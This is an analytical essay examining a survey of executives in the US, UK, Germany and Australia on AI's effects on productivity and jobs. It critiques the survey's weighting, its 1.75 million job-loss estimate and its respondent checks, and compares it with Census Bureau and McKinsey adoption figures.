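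The one statistical advantage of weighting by responses is that a country with a small and therefore noisy sample can't swing the average much. But the result doesn't describe any real group of firms or workers. Germany's weight depends on how many letters the Bundesbank sent and how many of its three groups it surveyed in time. If the researchers had waited until March and received the same answers from all three groups, about 7,500 firms, the pooled productivity forecast would have fallen from 1.4% to 1.2% and the expected job cut from 0.7% to 0.4%.

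### Results by country

The country results don't have this problem. Output in the table is the sum of the effects on employment and sales per employee, apart from small rounding differences.

| | All | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Past three years** | | | | | |
| Firms reporting no effect on sales per employee | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Firms reporting no effect on employment | over 90% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
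| Sales per employee | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Employment | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Implied output | +0.28% | +0.15% | +0.15% | +0.32% | +0.82% |
| **Next three years** | | | | | |
| Sales per employee | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Employment | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |
| Implied output | +0.76% | +1.06% | +0.50% | +0.81% | +0.96% |

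The pooled effect on past employment is zero only because small gains in Germany and Australia cancel small losses in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Executives in the four countries disagree much more about jobs than about output. British executives expect more than twice the productivity gain that German executives do but a smaller rise in output, because they expect nearly three quarters of the gain to take the form of lower employment. American executives expect that share to be about half, and German executives expect it to be almost zero.

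Yotzov and colleagues suggest that executives in Germany and Australia may expect smaller effects on employment because their labour markets are more regulated. This explanation fits Germany, where executives expect less change in either direction, better than it fits Australia. In Australia, 16% of firms expect AI to reduce employment and 16% expect it to increase employment, so nearly a third expect some change, not far below the 37% across all four countries. Australian executives disagree about the direction, and because the weights are missing, the figures probably understate the cuts that larger firms expect.

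Australian executives are also unusual in expecting AI to add about as much to output over the next three years as it did over the past three. Their answers imply that it has added 0.82% and will add another 0.96%. American executives expect AI to add seven times as much over the next three years as it did over the past three.

In the slides for their March talk at the San Francisco Fed, Yotzov and colleagues conclude that firms expect AI to roughly double American productivity growth. American firms forecast a gain of about 0.75% a year, which would double productivity growth only if it would otherwise be 0.75%. American output per hour has grown about twice that fast over the past two decades. Measured against that rate, AI would raise productivity growth by about half, still a very large effect for one technology.

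### Why output is a sum

A firm's sales equal its number of employees multiplied by its sales per employee. For small changes, the percentage change in sales is therefore close to the sum of the percentage changes in those two numbers. A firm that raises sales per employee by 2% and cuts its staff by 1% sells about 1% more. The exact increase is 0.98%, since 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098.

The boxes introduce larger errors for individual firms. Suppose AI lets a firm sell 3% more with 3% fewer people. Its sales per employee rise by 6.2%, so the executive should tick "large positive" for productivity and "small negative" for employment. Those answers count as 7.5% and −2.5%, which add up to a 5% rise in output, when the true rise is 3%. Other combinations produce errors in the opposite direction, and the average is accurate only if the errors roughly cancel.

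The results for British industries suggest that some executives did not check the two answers against each other. Yotzov and colleagues publish industry forecasts for sales per employee and for employment, but not for output. Adding the two gives the implied forecast for output, shown in the last column of the table.

| British industry | Sales per employee | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
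| Information and communications | +2.8% | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Professional and scientific | +2.5% | −1.2% | +1.3% |
| Wholesale and retail | +1.9% | −2.0% | −0.1% |
| Construction | +0.7% | −0.8% | −0.1% |
| Accommodation and food | +1.2% | −1.8% | −0.6% |

Some hotel and restaurant executives who expected AI to replace staff probably ticked a job cut and then ticked "no effect" for sales per employee because they expected sales to stay the same. But with the same sales and fewer employees, sales per employee must rise. Taken literally, the answers mean that hotels and restaurants expect AI to reduce their sales, and it is hard to see why it would. The industry figures also rest on fairly few firms, about 140 per industry on average, and weighting by employment lets a few big chains dominate. The tiny negative numbers for construction and retail could easily be due to rounding.

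Some executives may also have mixed up AI's effect with their firm's general prospects. Among otherwise similar British firms, those that expected their employment to grow 10 percentage points faster in 2025 forecast an effect of AI on jobs that was about half a point less negative. AI may be helping the growing firms, but executives who are about to hire many people may also find it hard to imagine AI removing jobs.

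### The estimate of 1.75 million jobs

In the February text, Yotzov and colleagues calculated the figure of 1.75 million as 0.7% of 250 million, noting that more than 250 million people work in the four countries. In the March text, they kept the 1.75 million but left out the 250 million.

The calculation combines two numbers that shouldn't be combined, because they reflect different mixes of countries. The 0.7% is an average that gives Germany two fifths of the weight and the United States less than a fifth. But most of the 250 million workers are in the United States, where roughly 164 million people work, compared with 46 million in Germany, 34 million in the United Kingdom and 15 million in Australia.

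The next table applies each country's own forecast to its own workforce. None of these job numbers are in the paper.

| | Weight by responses | Weight by workforce | Expected effect on employment | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 63% | −1.19% | −1,950,000 |
| United Kingdom | 32% | 13% | −1.36% | −460,000 |
| Germany | 40% | 18% | −0.06% | −30,000 |
| Australia | 10% | 6% | +0.05% | +10,000 |
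| All four | 100% | 100% | −0.94% | −2,430,000 |

The total is about 2.4 million jobs, nearly 40% more than the paper's estimate of 1.75 million for all four countries. The American share alone exceeds that estimate. An error of five million in the American workforce figure would change the result by only about 60,000 jobs.

With the same weights, the productivity forecast rises from 1.4% to 1.9% and the output forecast from 0.8% to 0.9%. The results for the past three years barely change, because firms in the countries with the most weight gave similar answers. About 90% of firms still report no effect on productivity, and the average gain is 0.26% instead of 0.29%.

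Both job estimates are probably too high in one respect, because they apply business executives' forecasts to everyone who works. The American panel leaves out government, and federal, state and local governments employ more than 20 million people. Removing 20 million workers from the American total would lower the estimate of 2.4 million by about 240,000. Many self-employed people don't belong in the calculation either.

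The estimated job loss also depends on the value assigned to the top box. The paper's method would give about 1.3 million fewer jobs if large effects counted as 5%, and about 2.1 million fewer if they counted as 10%.

"Fewer jobs" means fewer than there would have been without AI, so total employment could still rise. In March, Yotzov and colleagues also cautioned that they hadn't asked executives to predict how the wider economy would respond. If AI makes firms more productive, their owners, staff or customers end up with more money to spend, and that spending creates jobs at other firms. A hotel manager estimating AI's effect on the hotel's own staff has no reason to consider guests who can afford to travel because AI made another company more profitable.

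Adding up firms' forecasts can also count the same sales twice. If every firm in an industry expects AI to help it win customers from its rivals, the industry's output will rise by less than the sum of their forecasts.

### How many AI users have seen an effect

The 89% of firms that report no effect on productivity almost certainly include firms without AI, so up to one in six firms that use AI may have seen an effect. That share is lower if some firms without AI also reported an effect, perhaps because they lost customers to a competitor using AI.

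This upper limit is the share of firms that reported an effect divided by the share that use AI, and it differs a lot between countries.

| Highest possible share of AI-using firms reporting an effect | On sales per employee | On employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 15% |
| Germany | 14% | 8% |
| Australia | 36% | 32% |
| All four | 16% | under 15% |

American firms are the most likely to use AI, but those that use it are the least likely to report that it has changed productivity. In Australia, where firms are the least likely to use AI, up to a third of users report an effect. This could be because American firms count lighter uses as AI. The Australian panel also differs from the others in its weights and possibly its recruitment, so the contrast may have little to do with AI.

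Some firms reported an effect on productivity, and some reported an effect on employment. The share of AI users that reported at least one of these effects is between 16%, if the two groups overlap completely, and 30%, if no firm reported both. The published percentages can't narrow this range, but a simple count of the firm-level responses would give the exact share, since they include both answers for each firm.

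The average boost of 0.29% is across all firms, including the 89% that count as zero. In its May summary, the NBER gives this figure in the same sentence as "the minority that do report effects", so a reader could easily mistake it for the average gain among only those firms. Dividing 0.29% by the 11% of firms that reported an effect gives an average of about 2.6% for those firms. The same calculation gives between 2.3% and 2.7% in each country.

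Those figures are so similar because most of the firms that reported an effect ticked "small positive", which always counts as 2.5%. The averages for the past three years therefore mostly reflect how many firms noticed gains and contain very little information about their size.

Some firms had also had little time to see an effect. Judging by the rise in British adoption during 2025, about one in seven of the British firms using AI in the winter had probably started within the past year, yet their executives answered a question about AI's effect over three years.

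## Who answered, and how the authors checked the answers

In the March abstract, Yotzov and colleagues describe their respondents as nearly 6,000 "senior business executives". Most were, but nearly a third of the Americans probably held some other job. The authors trust the answers mainly because the American and British respondents are volunteers whose identities recruiters have confirmed, and because both panels have a good record of reporting sales and employment accurately. That record is much weaker evidence that their answers about AI are accurate, because AI's effect on a firm never appears in any accounts.

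### Respondents' positions

| Country | CEOs, CFOs and other senior managers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | Average, January 2017 to January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 93% (64% CFOs, 14% CEOs, 15% other senior managers) | Average, 2017 to 2025 |
| Germany | Over 90% | Not given |
| Australia | 87% | Not given |

The American and British figures are long-run averages for the whole panel, not counts of the people who answered the AI questions. The American average covers a period that ended ten months before those questions went out. The German figure appears only in a footnote to the February text by Yotzov and colleagues.

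If the same shares applied in the AI waves, about 330 Americans, 140 Britons, 80 Australians and at most 250 Germans were not senior managers, or up to 800 people in total, about one in eight. In the Bank of England's summary of the DMP, Bunn and colleagues make a similar simplification when they write that the panel collects information from chief financial officers, who are about two thirds of respondents.

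The mix of job titles affects the results on executives' own use of AI. In Britain, CEOs average 2.1 hours a week, other senior managers about 1.8, and CFOs 1.2. Weighting the three groups by their usual shares of the panel gives 1.4 hours, which matches the published British average, so the people who answered in the winter probably held much the same mix of jobs. A panel made up entirely of CEOs might have reported 50% more use. Part of that difference may come from the executives' firms rather than their job titles, because recruiters turn to the CEO when they can't find a CFO.

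### What a finance chief can see

CFOs see their firm's payroll, sales figures and software invoices, so they are a good source on how many people the firm employs and whether it plans to replace those who leave.

AI use further down the firm is harder for executives to see. A sales assistant might draft emails with a free chatbot, which generates no invoice, or a supplier might add AI features to software the firm already uses without changing the invoice. In either case, a finance chief could honestly answer that the firm doesn't use AI, so adoption may be higher than the survey suggests.

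The problem is probably worse at large firms. In a company with 100 employees, the finance chief can ask around, but in one with 10,000, most of the work happens in departments the finance chief rarely visits. The American, British and German results are weighted by employment, so the executives furthest from the daily work influence them most.

More than two thirds of the executives also use AI for an hour a week or less, so they have little experience of their own to draw on.

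### Why payment attracts impostors

Yotzov and colleagues argue that most respondents to paid online surveys of rare groups, such as senior executives, can be impostors. They cite a share as high as 80%.

*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A substantial number of participants lied to qualify, about characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned. Some lied because the study stated who could take part. Others had failed to qualify before and guessed why, or had learned from similar studies what researchers wanted.

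Impostors can outnumber genuine respondents even when most people are honest. A paid survey website might have 10,000 members, of whom 100 are executives. If only 4% of the other 9,900 pretend to be executives, the sample will have 396 impostors and 100 real executives, so about 80% of it will be fake.

The share is much lower when the required characteristic is common. For *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, Hydock (2017) advertised a 50-cent survey for women only on Mechanical Turk, then looked up the participants in a database of about 45,000 workers. Of the 240 he found, 31 (12.9%) had previously given their gender as male. Nine of those 31 gave it as male again at the end of the survey, so they may simply have ignored the restriction. In a survey for people over 35, 10.5% had previously reported a younger age.

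Hydock also tried hiding the requirement. He paid people ten cents to answer 12 general questions, without telling them which one determined eligibility, and invited those who qualified to the main survey. The share of impostors fell to 1.9% in the survey of women and to zero in the survey of over-35s.

Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, studied a rarer group through a commercial supplier. They hired a well-known market research firm to find current and former members of the US Army. To catch impostors, they asked a question about saluting that any soldier should be able to answer, followed by questions about rank, deployments and other career details. Their results were:

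- 43.3% of respondents failed the question about saluting.
- 35.5% passed it but described a career that federal law or Army rules make impossible.
- 3.0% described a career that was highly improbable.

Together these make 81.8%, and the rate was similar in both rounds of the survey, which used different suppliers of respondents.

The impostors also seemed to learn how to pass the saluting question. In the first round, a wrong answer ended the survey at once, which revealed the question's purpose. Partway through that round, the share who answered it correctly but then described an impossible career rose from 15.4% to 65.9%. In the second round, Bell and Gift let people who failed continue for a while before ending the survey, and the failure rate on the question rose from 30.6% to 62.7%.

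None of these studies was about executives, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for business surveys. It is still a reason for caution, because executives are rare and it is hard to write a question that every finance chief can answer and nobody else can look up.

### How well the four panels avoid them

The American and British panels avoid most of this problem because recruiters choose a firm and telephone it, so nobody can join just by claiming to be a finance chief. The main remaining risk is that a busy executive could forward the link to an assistant without the bank finding out.

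The German panel has no such phone call, but its invitation goes to the firm's address and offers no money, so an outsider has little chance or reason to pose as a manager.

The Australian answers are the hardest to assess, since Macquarie may have paid its respondents and relies on data checks to catch false answers. Bell and Gift found that such checks can fail. According to *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, excluding too many suspicious answers can also distort the findings, because some of those answers add to the diversity of the sample.

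Fake respondents who ticked boxes at random could explain part of the Australian results, but not all of them. If 90% of genuine executives reported no effect and 14% of the sample chose among the five boxes at random, the share reporting no effect would drop to about 80%, close to the Australian figures. But random answers would be split equally between gains and losses, pulling the average towards zero, and Australian respondents reported the largest average gains of the four countries. Fake respondents could have produced those averages only if they favoured positive answers.

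### What relying on volunteers costs

An unpaid panel depends on executives who want to take part. Yotzov and colleagues say American respondents do so to share their views, keep up a relationship with the Federal Reserve and receive the survey results, and perhaps out of a sense of civic duty. People with those motives are less likely to lie about who they are, but they aren't a random selection of executives.

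The possible error depends on how many firms answer and how different the others are:

error = (1 − share of firms that answer) × (average among firms that answer − average among the rest)

In the early years of the American panel, only about 16% of the people recruiters reached became regular or semi-regular respondents. If 78% of the firms that answer use AI, as in the American results, but only 68% of the other firms do, the survey would overstate AI use by 8.4 percentage points, which is the 10-point difference multiplied by the 84% who don't respond. The true figure would be just under 70%. Adding more respondents of the same kind wouldn't reduce this error.

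Nobody knows the size or direction of the difference. Well-organised firms may find time for both a central bank survey and new technology, which would make adoption look too high. But firms busy rebuilding around AI may have no time for surveys, which would make AI's effects look too small. Weights by industry and size can't correct for either, because these firms would differ from others of the same size in the same industry.

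Paying respondents wouldn't remove this bias, since people also choose whether to join paid panels. Payment would attract different volunteers and add the risk that some are impostors.

### The three checks

Yotzov and colleagues tested the quality of the panels by comparing their data with other information.

| Data from the panel | Compared with | Panels | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in sales and employment | National figures for GDP and employment | SBU and DMP | About ten |
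| Year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment | Growth at the same firms a year later | SBU and DMP | 2014–2025 (SBU), 2017–2025 (DMP) |
| Levels of sales and employment | Company accounts | DMP | 2017–2024 |

The checks leave out the German and Australian panels, which supplied about half of the responses. Even so, Yotzov and colleagues begin their results by claiming to have established "the broad representative nature of our four national firm surveys". The checks can't support that claim for Germany or Australia. The Australian panel was too new for a useful comparison, but the Bundesbank had more than five years of German data.

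### Growth compared with national figures

Over about ten years, sales growth in the American and British panels rose and fell with each country's GDP, and employment growth did so with national employment. The American employment figures come from ADP, a private payroll company, and the other three series come from government statistics. Yotzov and colleagues conclude that the surveys are "accurate and representative of macro aggregates".

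The charts can't support such a broad conclusion, because the researchers first adjusted the panel data to have the same average and the same variance as the national figures. In effect, they calculated

adjusted growth = national average + (panel growth − panel average) × (national spread / panel spread)

where spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much growth varies over time. Suppose the panel's firms grew by 8%, 10% and 12% in three successive years while the economy grew by 1%, 2% and 3%. After the adjustment, the two lines on the chart would be identical, even though the firms grew several times faster than the economy.

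Adjusting the data is reasonable because the levels would differ even in a perfect sample. Sales include goods and services that firms buy from each other, which GDP counts only once, and only firms that survive can keep answering. But after the adjustment, the charts can only show whether the panel's growth rises and falls at the right times.

The pandemic makes even that test easier to pass. Almost any group of firms would have recorded the collapse of 2020 and the recovery, and those swings were far larger than any others in the decade. Yotzov and colleagues write that the match is similarly good before and after the pandemic, which is more informative than a match during it.

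The main AI results are levels, such as 69% of firms using AI or a 1.4% rise in productivity. A panel that overstated AI use by 20 percentage points could still track changes in GDP perfectly.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Each quarter, executives forecast their firm's sales and employment growth over the next 12 months. Yotzov and colleagues compared these forecasts with the growth the same firms reported a year later. They describe the forecasts as accurate and say this makes them more confident in the executives' forecasts about AI.

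The published slopes are 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. They almost certainly belong to the British charts, because they come from 35,857 and 40,717 comparisons, which would be hard to collect from the smaller American panel. A slope of 0.49 means that if one firm forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another, its sales grew about 5 points faster on average.

With ideal forecasts, the slope would be 1. One simple explanation for a lower figure is that each forecast combines a sound estimate with random error. In that case,

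slope = variance of sound estimates / (variance of sound estimates + variance of errors)

and a slope of about a half means that the errors vary about as much as the sound estimates do. Executives may also expect a very good or very bad year to continue when it usually doesn't.

The slope gives reason to suspect that firms' forecasts of AI's effects differ more from one another than the actual effects will, but it doesn't mean that the average forecast is twice as high as it should be. If two firms forecast growth of 0% and 10% and then grow by 2.5% and 7.5%, the slope is 0.5 but the average forecast of 5% is right. These charts therefore don't justify halving the 1.4% productivity forecast.

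The charts also make the forecasts look more precise than they are. Each dot is an average over many firms with similar forecasts, so individual errors largely cancel. The share of the variation in growth that the forecasts explain is the slope squared times the ratio of the forecasts' variance to the variance of actual growth. For sales, the slope is 0.49, so the forecasts would explain 24% of the variation if they varied as much as actual growth. Actual growth usually varies more, so the share is probably lower. The slope's 90% confidence interval is narrow (0.48 to 0.51) because there are so many forecasts, so it doesn't show that they are accurate.

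The comparison also includes only firms that answered again a year later. It therefore leaves out firms that closed in the meantime, and probably few of their executives had forecast the closure.

These results are still evidence in favour of the panels, because people who invented numbers or ticked boxes at random would produce a slope close to zero. British executives clearly know something about where their firms are heading.

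### Answers compared with company accounts

The comparison with company accounts is the best evidence that British respondents know the basic facts about their firms. Yotzov and colleagues matched DMP answers on sales and employment to the accounts for the same financial year and found a very strong relationship. They didn't rescale the answers, so the comparison also tests whether respondents gave the right amounts. An impostor who didn't know the firm would probably give figures that didn't match the accounts.

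The test is not precise, though, because the charts use logarithmic scales and group the answers into 20 dots, each covering 5% of the observations. The employment chart runs from about seven employees to about 3,000, so overstating employment by 20% would move an executive's answer by only about 3% of the length of the axis.

Sales and employment are also facts that a finance chief can look up, unlike AI's effect on them.

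### Whether skill at forecasting sales extends to AI

Suppose a retailer's finance director predicts that sales will grow by 6% over the next year, including 2 points from AI, and sales then grow by 6%. AI may have contributed 2 points, nothing or 5 points, with the rest coming from a new shop or a rival's closure. The director's sales forecast would count as accurate in every case when compared with the outcome.

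Executives also learn from their mistakes in forecasting sales, because they see the results every year. They get no such feedback about AI's effect, so an executive who overestimates it in 2025 can easily do so again in 2026.

The expected effects of AI are also small. British executives expect it to cut employment by 1.36% over three years, or a little under 0.5% a year, while the chart of their ordinary employment forecasts runs from −40% to +40%. An executive who is good at telling a growing firm from a shrinking one may still be unable to detect a change of half a percentage point from a single cause.

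The forecasts about AI also cover three years instead of one. When executives look back in the winter of 2028–29, researchers will be able to compare those answers with the earlier predictions, but both will be opinions about AI's effect, so an executive who has always been enthusiastic about AI could give consistent answers that are wrong both times.

### The case for asking executives anyway

Yotzov and colleagues argue in the March text that the alternatives to surveying executives are worse. AI is changing so quickly that past trends are a poor guide. If its effects are unprecedented, historical comparisons don't help much either, and theoretical models need good data to be convincing. Even technologists and AI companies can't know every part of the economy, while executives at least know their own firms.

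This is a good reason to ask a hotel manager about hotels and a builder about construction. Averaging the executives' answers also helps when their mistakes are unrelated, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate.

But many of their mistakes are probably related. Executives read the same news, and the February text reports a twentyfold rise in media attention to AI since 2020. They also hear from the same consultants and software companies. If the errors in any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, and each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

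σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors in 6,000 forecasts had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average forecast's error would be almost exactly σ²/10, where σ² is the variance of a single forecast's error. The average would be no more reliable than that of ten executives whose errors were unrelated. The true correlation is unknown, but a large sample doesn't remove an error that most executives share.

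They could easily share one about the technology itself. A forecast for the next three years depends on how a firm would use AI and on what AI will be able to do by then. Executives have special knowledge of the first but usually not of the second.

The argument that past trends are a poor guide also weakens the authors' evidence. Executives built their forecasting record between 2014 and 2025, mostly by predicting ordinary business conditions. If AI makes the next three years very different, that record is a weaker reason to trust their current forecasts.

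The British panel could provide a more direct test. Executives who answered in early 2025 predicted AI's effect on employment up to early 2028. Researchers could use the panel's employment data to check whether employment at firms that expected AI to cut jobs falls relative to employment at similar firms that expected no effect. The firms might still differ in other ways, but the test would use actual headcounts rather than another estimate from executives of what AI had done.

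## Why other business surveys give different answers

Surveys of how many firms use AI have produced very different results. In the SBU, 78% of American firms were using AI in November 2025. A month later, the figure in the Census Bureau's BTOS was 18%. McKinsey's estimate for 2025 was 88% of organisations. Employment weights account for less than a quarter of the gap between the SBU and the BTOS. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in what each survey counts as using AI and in who answers.

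### Adoption in the four countries

Among the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, AI adoption is highest in the United States (78%), followed by the United Kingdom (71%), Germany (65%) and Australia (59%). The pooled average is 69%, or about 74% if each country is weighted by the size of its workforce.

Australia ranks last partly because its figure is not weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, gives the unweighted US figure as 69.4%. Australia is about 10 points behind that figure, compared with 19 points behind the weighted one, though the two panels may contain different mixes of large and small firms.

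British estimates vary as much as American ones. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official survey that put adoption at 9% in 2023 and an Institute of Directors survey that put it at 49% in 2025. In a third survey, by the London School of Economics and the Confederation of British Industry, 25% of firms had made specific investments in AI by 2024. These surveys differ in date and method. For example, a firm whose staff use a free chatbot has adopted AI without investing in it. The American surveys are easier to compare because the SBU and the BTOS ran within weeks of each other.

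### How the Census Bureau's survey works

The BTOS covers American businesses with employees, except farms. The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million of them into six groups and sends each group a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even so, about 117,000 businesses answered, more than a hundred times the 1,032 that answered the SBU's questions on AI.

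| | SBU | BTOS |
|---|---|---|
| Question about AI use | Which of seven technologies the firm currently uses | Whether the firm used AI in the last two weeks |
| Headline rate | Weighted by employment | Share of firms |
| Respondents | About 70% senior managers | Whoever fills in the form |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 27% of responses | 2% of responses |

### Firm size and weights

About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. The BTOS sample roughly matches the mix of firms, and 90% of its responses come from businesses of that size, compared with 38% in the SBU. Because large firms use AI more, Allen considers this difference in firm size the most important reason for the gap.

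Weighting by employment seems to matter less than Allen suggested. In a figure published a month after Allen's note, the BTOS adoption rate rose from 18% to 32% when Bonney and colleagues weighted the answers by employment. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap and leaves 46 unexplained.

The gap is also large among firms of similar size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census data by firm size and found that about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in early 2026. In the SBU, firms of that size have the highest adoption of any size group, and the average for all firms is 78%, so their rate must be higher than that.

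### Seven boxes or one question

The SBU's checklist includes text generation with large language models. BTOS respondents had to decide for themselves whether anything their business did was AI, and the examples they saw were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. An office manager whose colleagues draft letters with ChatGPT would recognise that use in the SBU's list, but could easily answer no in the BTOS.

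The SBU counts some firms without chatbots as AI users because they use other items on its list. But the employment-weighted rate for text generation alone is 54%, well above the BTOS rate of 32% for AI of every kind.

Bonney and colleagues provide further evidence that firms report more AI use when the questions are specific. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS that asked, among other things, whether workers used AI in their tasks. More firms reported such use than reported using AI in a business function, so some respondents evidently didn't think of their colleagues' use when they answered the more general question about business functions.

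| American firms using AI, late 2025 | Each response counts equally | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, AI in any business function | 18% | 32% |
| BTOS, AI in workers' tasks | 23% | 41% |
| SBU, text generation | 46% | 54% |
| SBU, any listed technology | 69% | 78% |

The SBU's unweighted figures describe the firms in its panel, which are much larger than typical American firms.

The surveys also cover different periods. "Currently" in the SBU can include a tool that a firm uses once a quarter, while the BTOS covers only the last two weeks. The difference in periods probably matters little. When the BTOS asked about expected use at any time in the next six months, the share of businesses rose only to 22%, and some of those firms were planning to use AI for the first time.

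### The new wording of November 2025

The Census Bureau unintentionally tested how much wording affects the answers when it changed its AI question in November 2025. The old question asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new question asked about AI "in any of its business functions".

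Goldschlag, an economist who writes for the Economic Innovation Group, used two businesses to illustrate the difficulty. One needs AI to make what it sells, and the other uses it only to automate customer service. The second business could answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

Under the old wording, adoption rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025. In the first survey with the new wording, from November 3 to 16, it was 17.3%. Adoption had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month, so growth at that pace accounts for less than one point of the jump, and the new wording added the other six or seven.

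The supplement began at the same time, and its many questions about AI might have prompted more businesses to report using it. But the rate was 17.5% in the first survey after the supplement ended, almost the same as in the first survey that included it.

Allen's figures by industry show what the old question missed. Measured adoption rose by 7.5 points to about 12% in manufacturing, more than double its previous level, and by 10.6 points to about 33% in professional services, an increase of only 47%. The old wording already counted a law firm that drafted contracts with AI, because contracts are what it sells, but not a factory that used AI only for marketing.

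Allen suggests that the old question had accustomed BTOS respondents to thinking of substantial uses of AI, and that they may have continued to leave out minor ones after the question changed. The bureau replaces its sample every year, so this habit should fade as new firms join. That fading could account for some of the later growth in measured adoption.

### The latest figures and a second rewording

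American adoption rose by more than 7 points over the following 11 months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census data, gives a rate of 24.6% for September 21 to October 4, 2026. Businesses predicted this growth fairly well. Around the start of the year they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were by late June. Executives' forecasts of adoption may therefore be more reliable than their forecasts of AI's effects.

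In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note that this was formerly called AI. Measured adoption was 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two surveys with the new name, so the change has had no obvious effect so far.

More respondents now say they don't know, though. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share at 13.9%, compared with 10 or 11% in late 2025, but notes that nobody has established a link to the new name. The bureau also changed the examples in the question, adding generative tools for marketing and coding. Better examples could raise the number of firms that answer yes while the unfamiliar name lowers it, and the overall rate doesn't show the size of each effect.

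### Who fills in the form

About one in ten BTOS respondents said in late 2025 that they didn't know whether their business used AI. The published rate counts them in the total but not as AI users. Even if all of their businesses used AI, the rate would have been only about 28% instead of 18%.

Respondents who wrongly answer no are a bigger concern. Allen cites the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals, in which 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Firms with any AI use employ all of these people plus coworkers who don't use it, so they should account for more than 41% of workers. The employment-weighted BTOS rate was 32%. The BTOS question about workers' tasks gave 41%, which would be high enough only if everyone at those firms used AI. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different workers, but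 it suggests that the BTOS misses a lot of informal use.

Executives may instead overstate their firms' AI use. Allen suggests that senior leaders might feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise the SBU figure. But 91% of the American executives also reported that AI had no effect on their sales per employee, and people trying to make their firms look advanced would probably have claimed some gains.

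Which firms respond could affect the results as much as who answers for them. The BTOS has a 10% response rate, so its respondents could differ a lot from the firms that don't respond. The SBU loses many firms during recruitment. It isn't possible to tell from the published data which survey is more biased.

Paying respondents can attract impostors, but it is unlikely to explain the American gap. The SBU pays nothing. The U.S. Census Bureau offers no money in its introduction to the questionnaire for the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), where it appeals to the value of the data for policymakers and businesses.

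### Why McKinsey's figure is so high

McKinsey's 88% is the share of organisations that use AI in at least one business function. The BTOS has asked almost the same question as McKinsey since November 2025, so wording can't explain why its rate was 70 points lower.

The mix of firms can explain part of the difference. Among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance, Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% used AI, or 60 to 70% when weighted by employment. Even a survey of only these firms would therefore give a figure well below McKinsey's if its respondents answered as they do in the BTOS.

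The remaining possible explanation is self-selection, since people whose organisations use AI are probably more eager than others to answer a survey about it. The SBU is less prone to this because its members join to answer questions about sales and employment, and AI is only an occasional subject. Yotzov and colleagues don't say in the March text whether McKinsey paid its respondents, so its figure can't be attributed to payment.

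The February comparison between McKinsey and the Census Bureau also mixed two ways of counting. The 9% that Yotzov and colleagues cited from the BTOS for early 2024 was weighted by employment, while the share of firms was 5%.

### Where the surveys agree

The American surveys agree much more about jobs than about adoption. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in the BTOS supplement said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6% reported no change, 2.8% an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result.

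These percentages almost certainly cover only firms that use AI. In the earlier round, about 5% of all businesses used AI, and 5.4% of those answering reported an effect on employment. If the 5.4% were a share of all businesses, more firms would have reported an effect from AI than used it.

The comparable group in the SBU is therefore its AI users, at most 14% of whom reported an effect on employment. That is about three times the BTOS figure of 4.3%, but the SBU's question covers three years instead of six months. In both surveys, the great majority of firms using AI reported no change in their number of employees.

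The industries that use AI most are also broadly the same across the surveys. Information, professional services and finance lead in both the BTOS and the British panel. In late 2025 the American adoption rates ranged from 37% in information to 8% in accommodation and food. Health care is an exception, with adoption slightly above the national average in the BTOS but below it in the British panel.

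Both American surveys show the highest adoption among the largest firms, but the BTOS gives a clearer view of the smallest. Over six surveys to early October 2026, BTOS adoption rates averaged 41% among firms with 250 or more employees, 24% among those with 20 to 49, and 23% among those with one to four. If British firms follow the same pattern, the very small businesses missing from the DMP use AI about as much as the smallest firms in it.

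### How deeply firms use AI

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the BTOS supplement. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production and distribution were among the least common.

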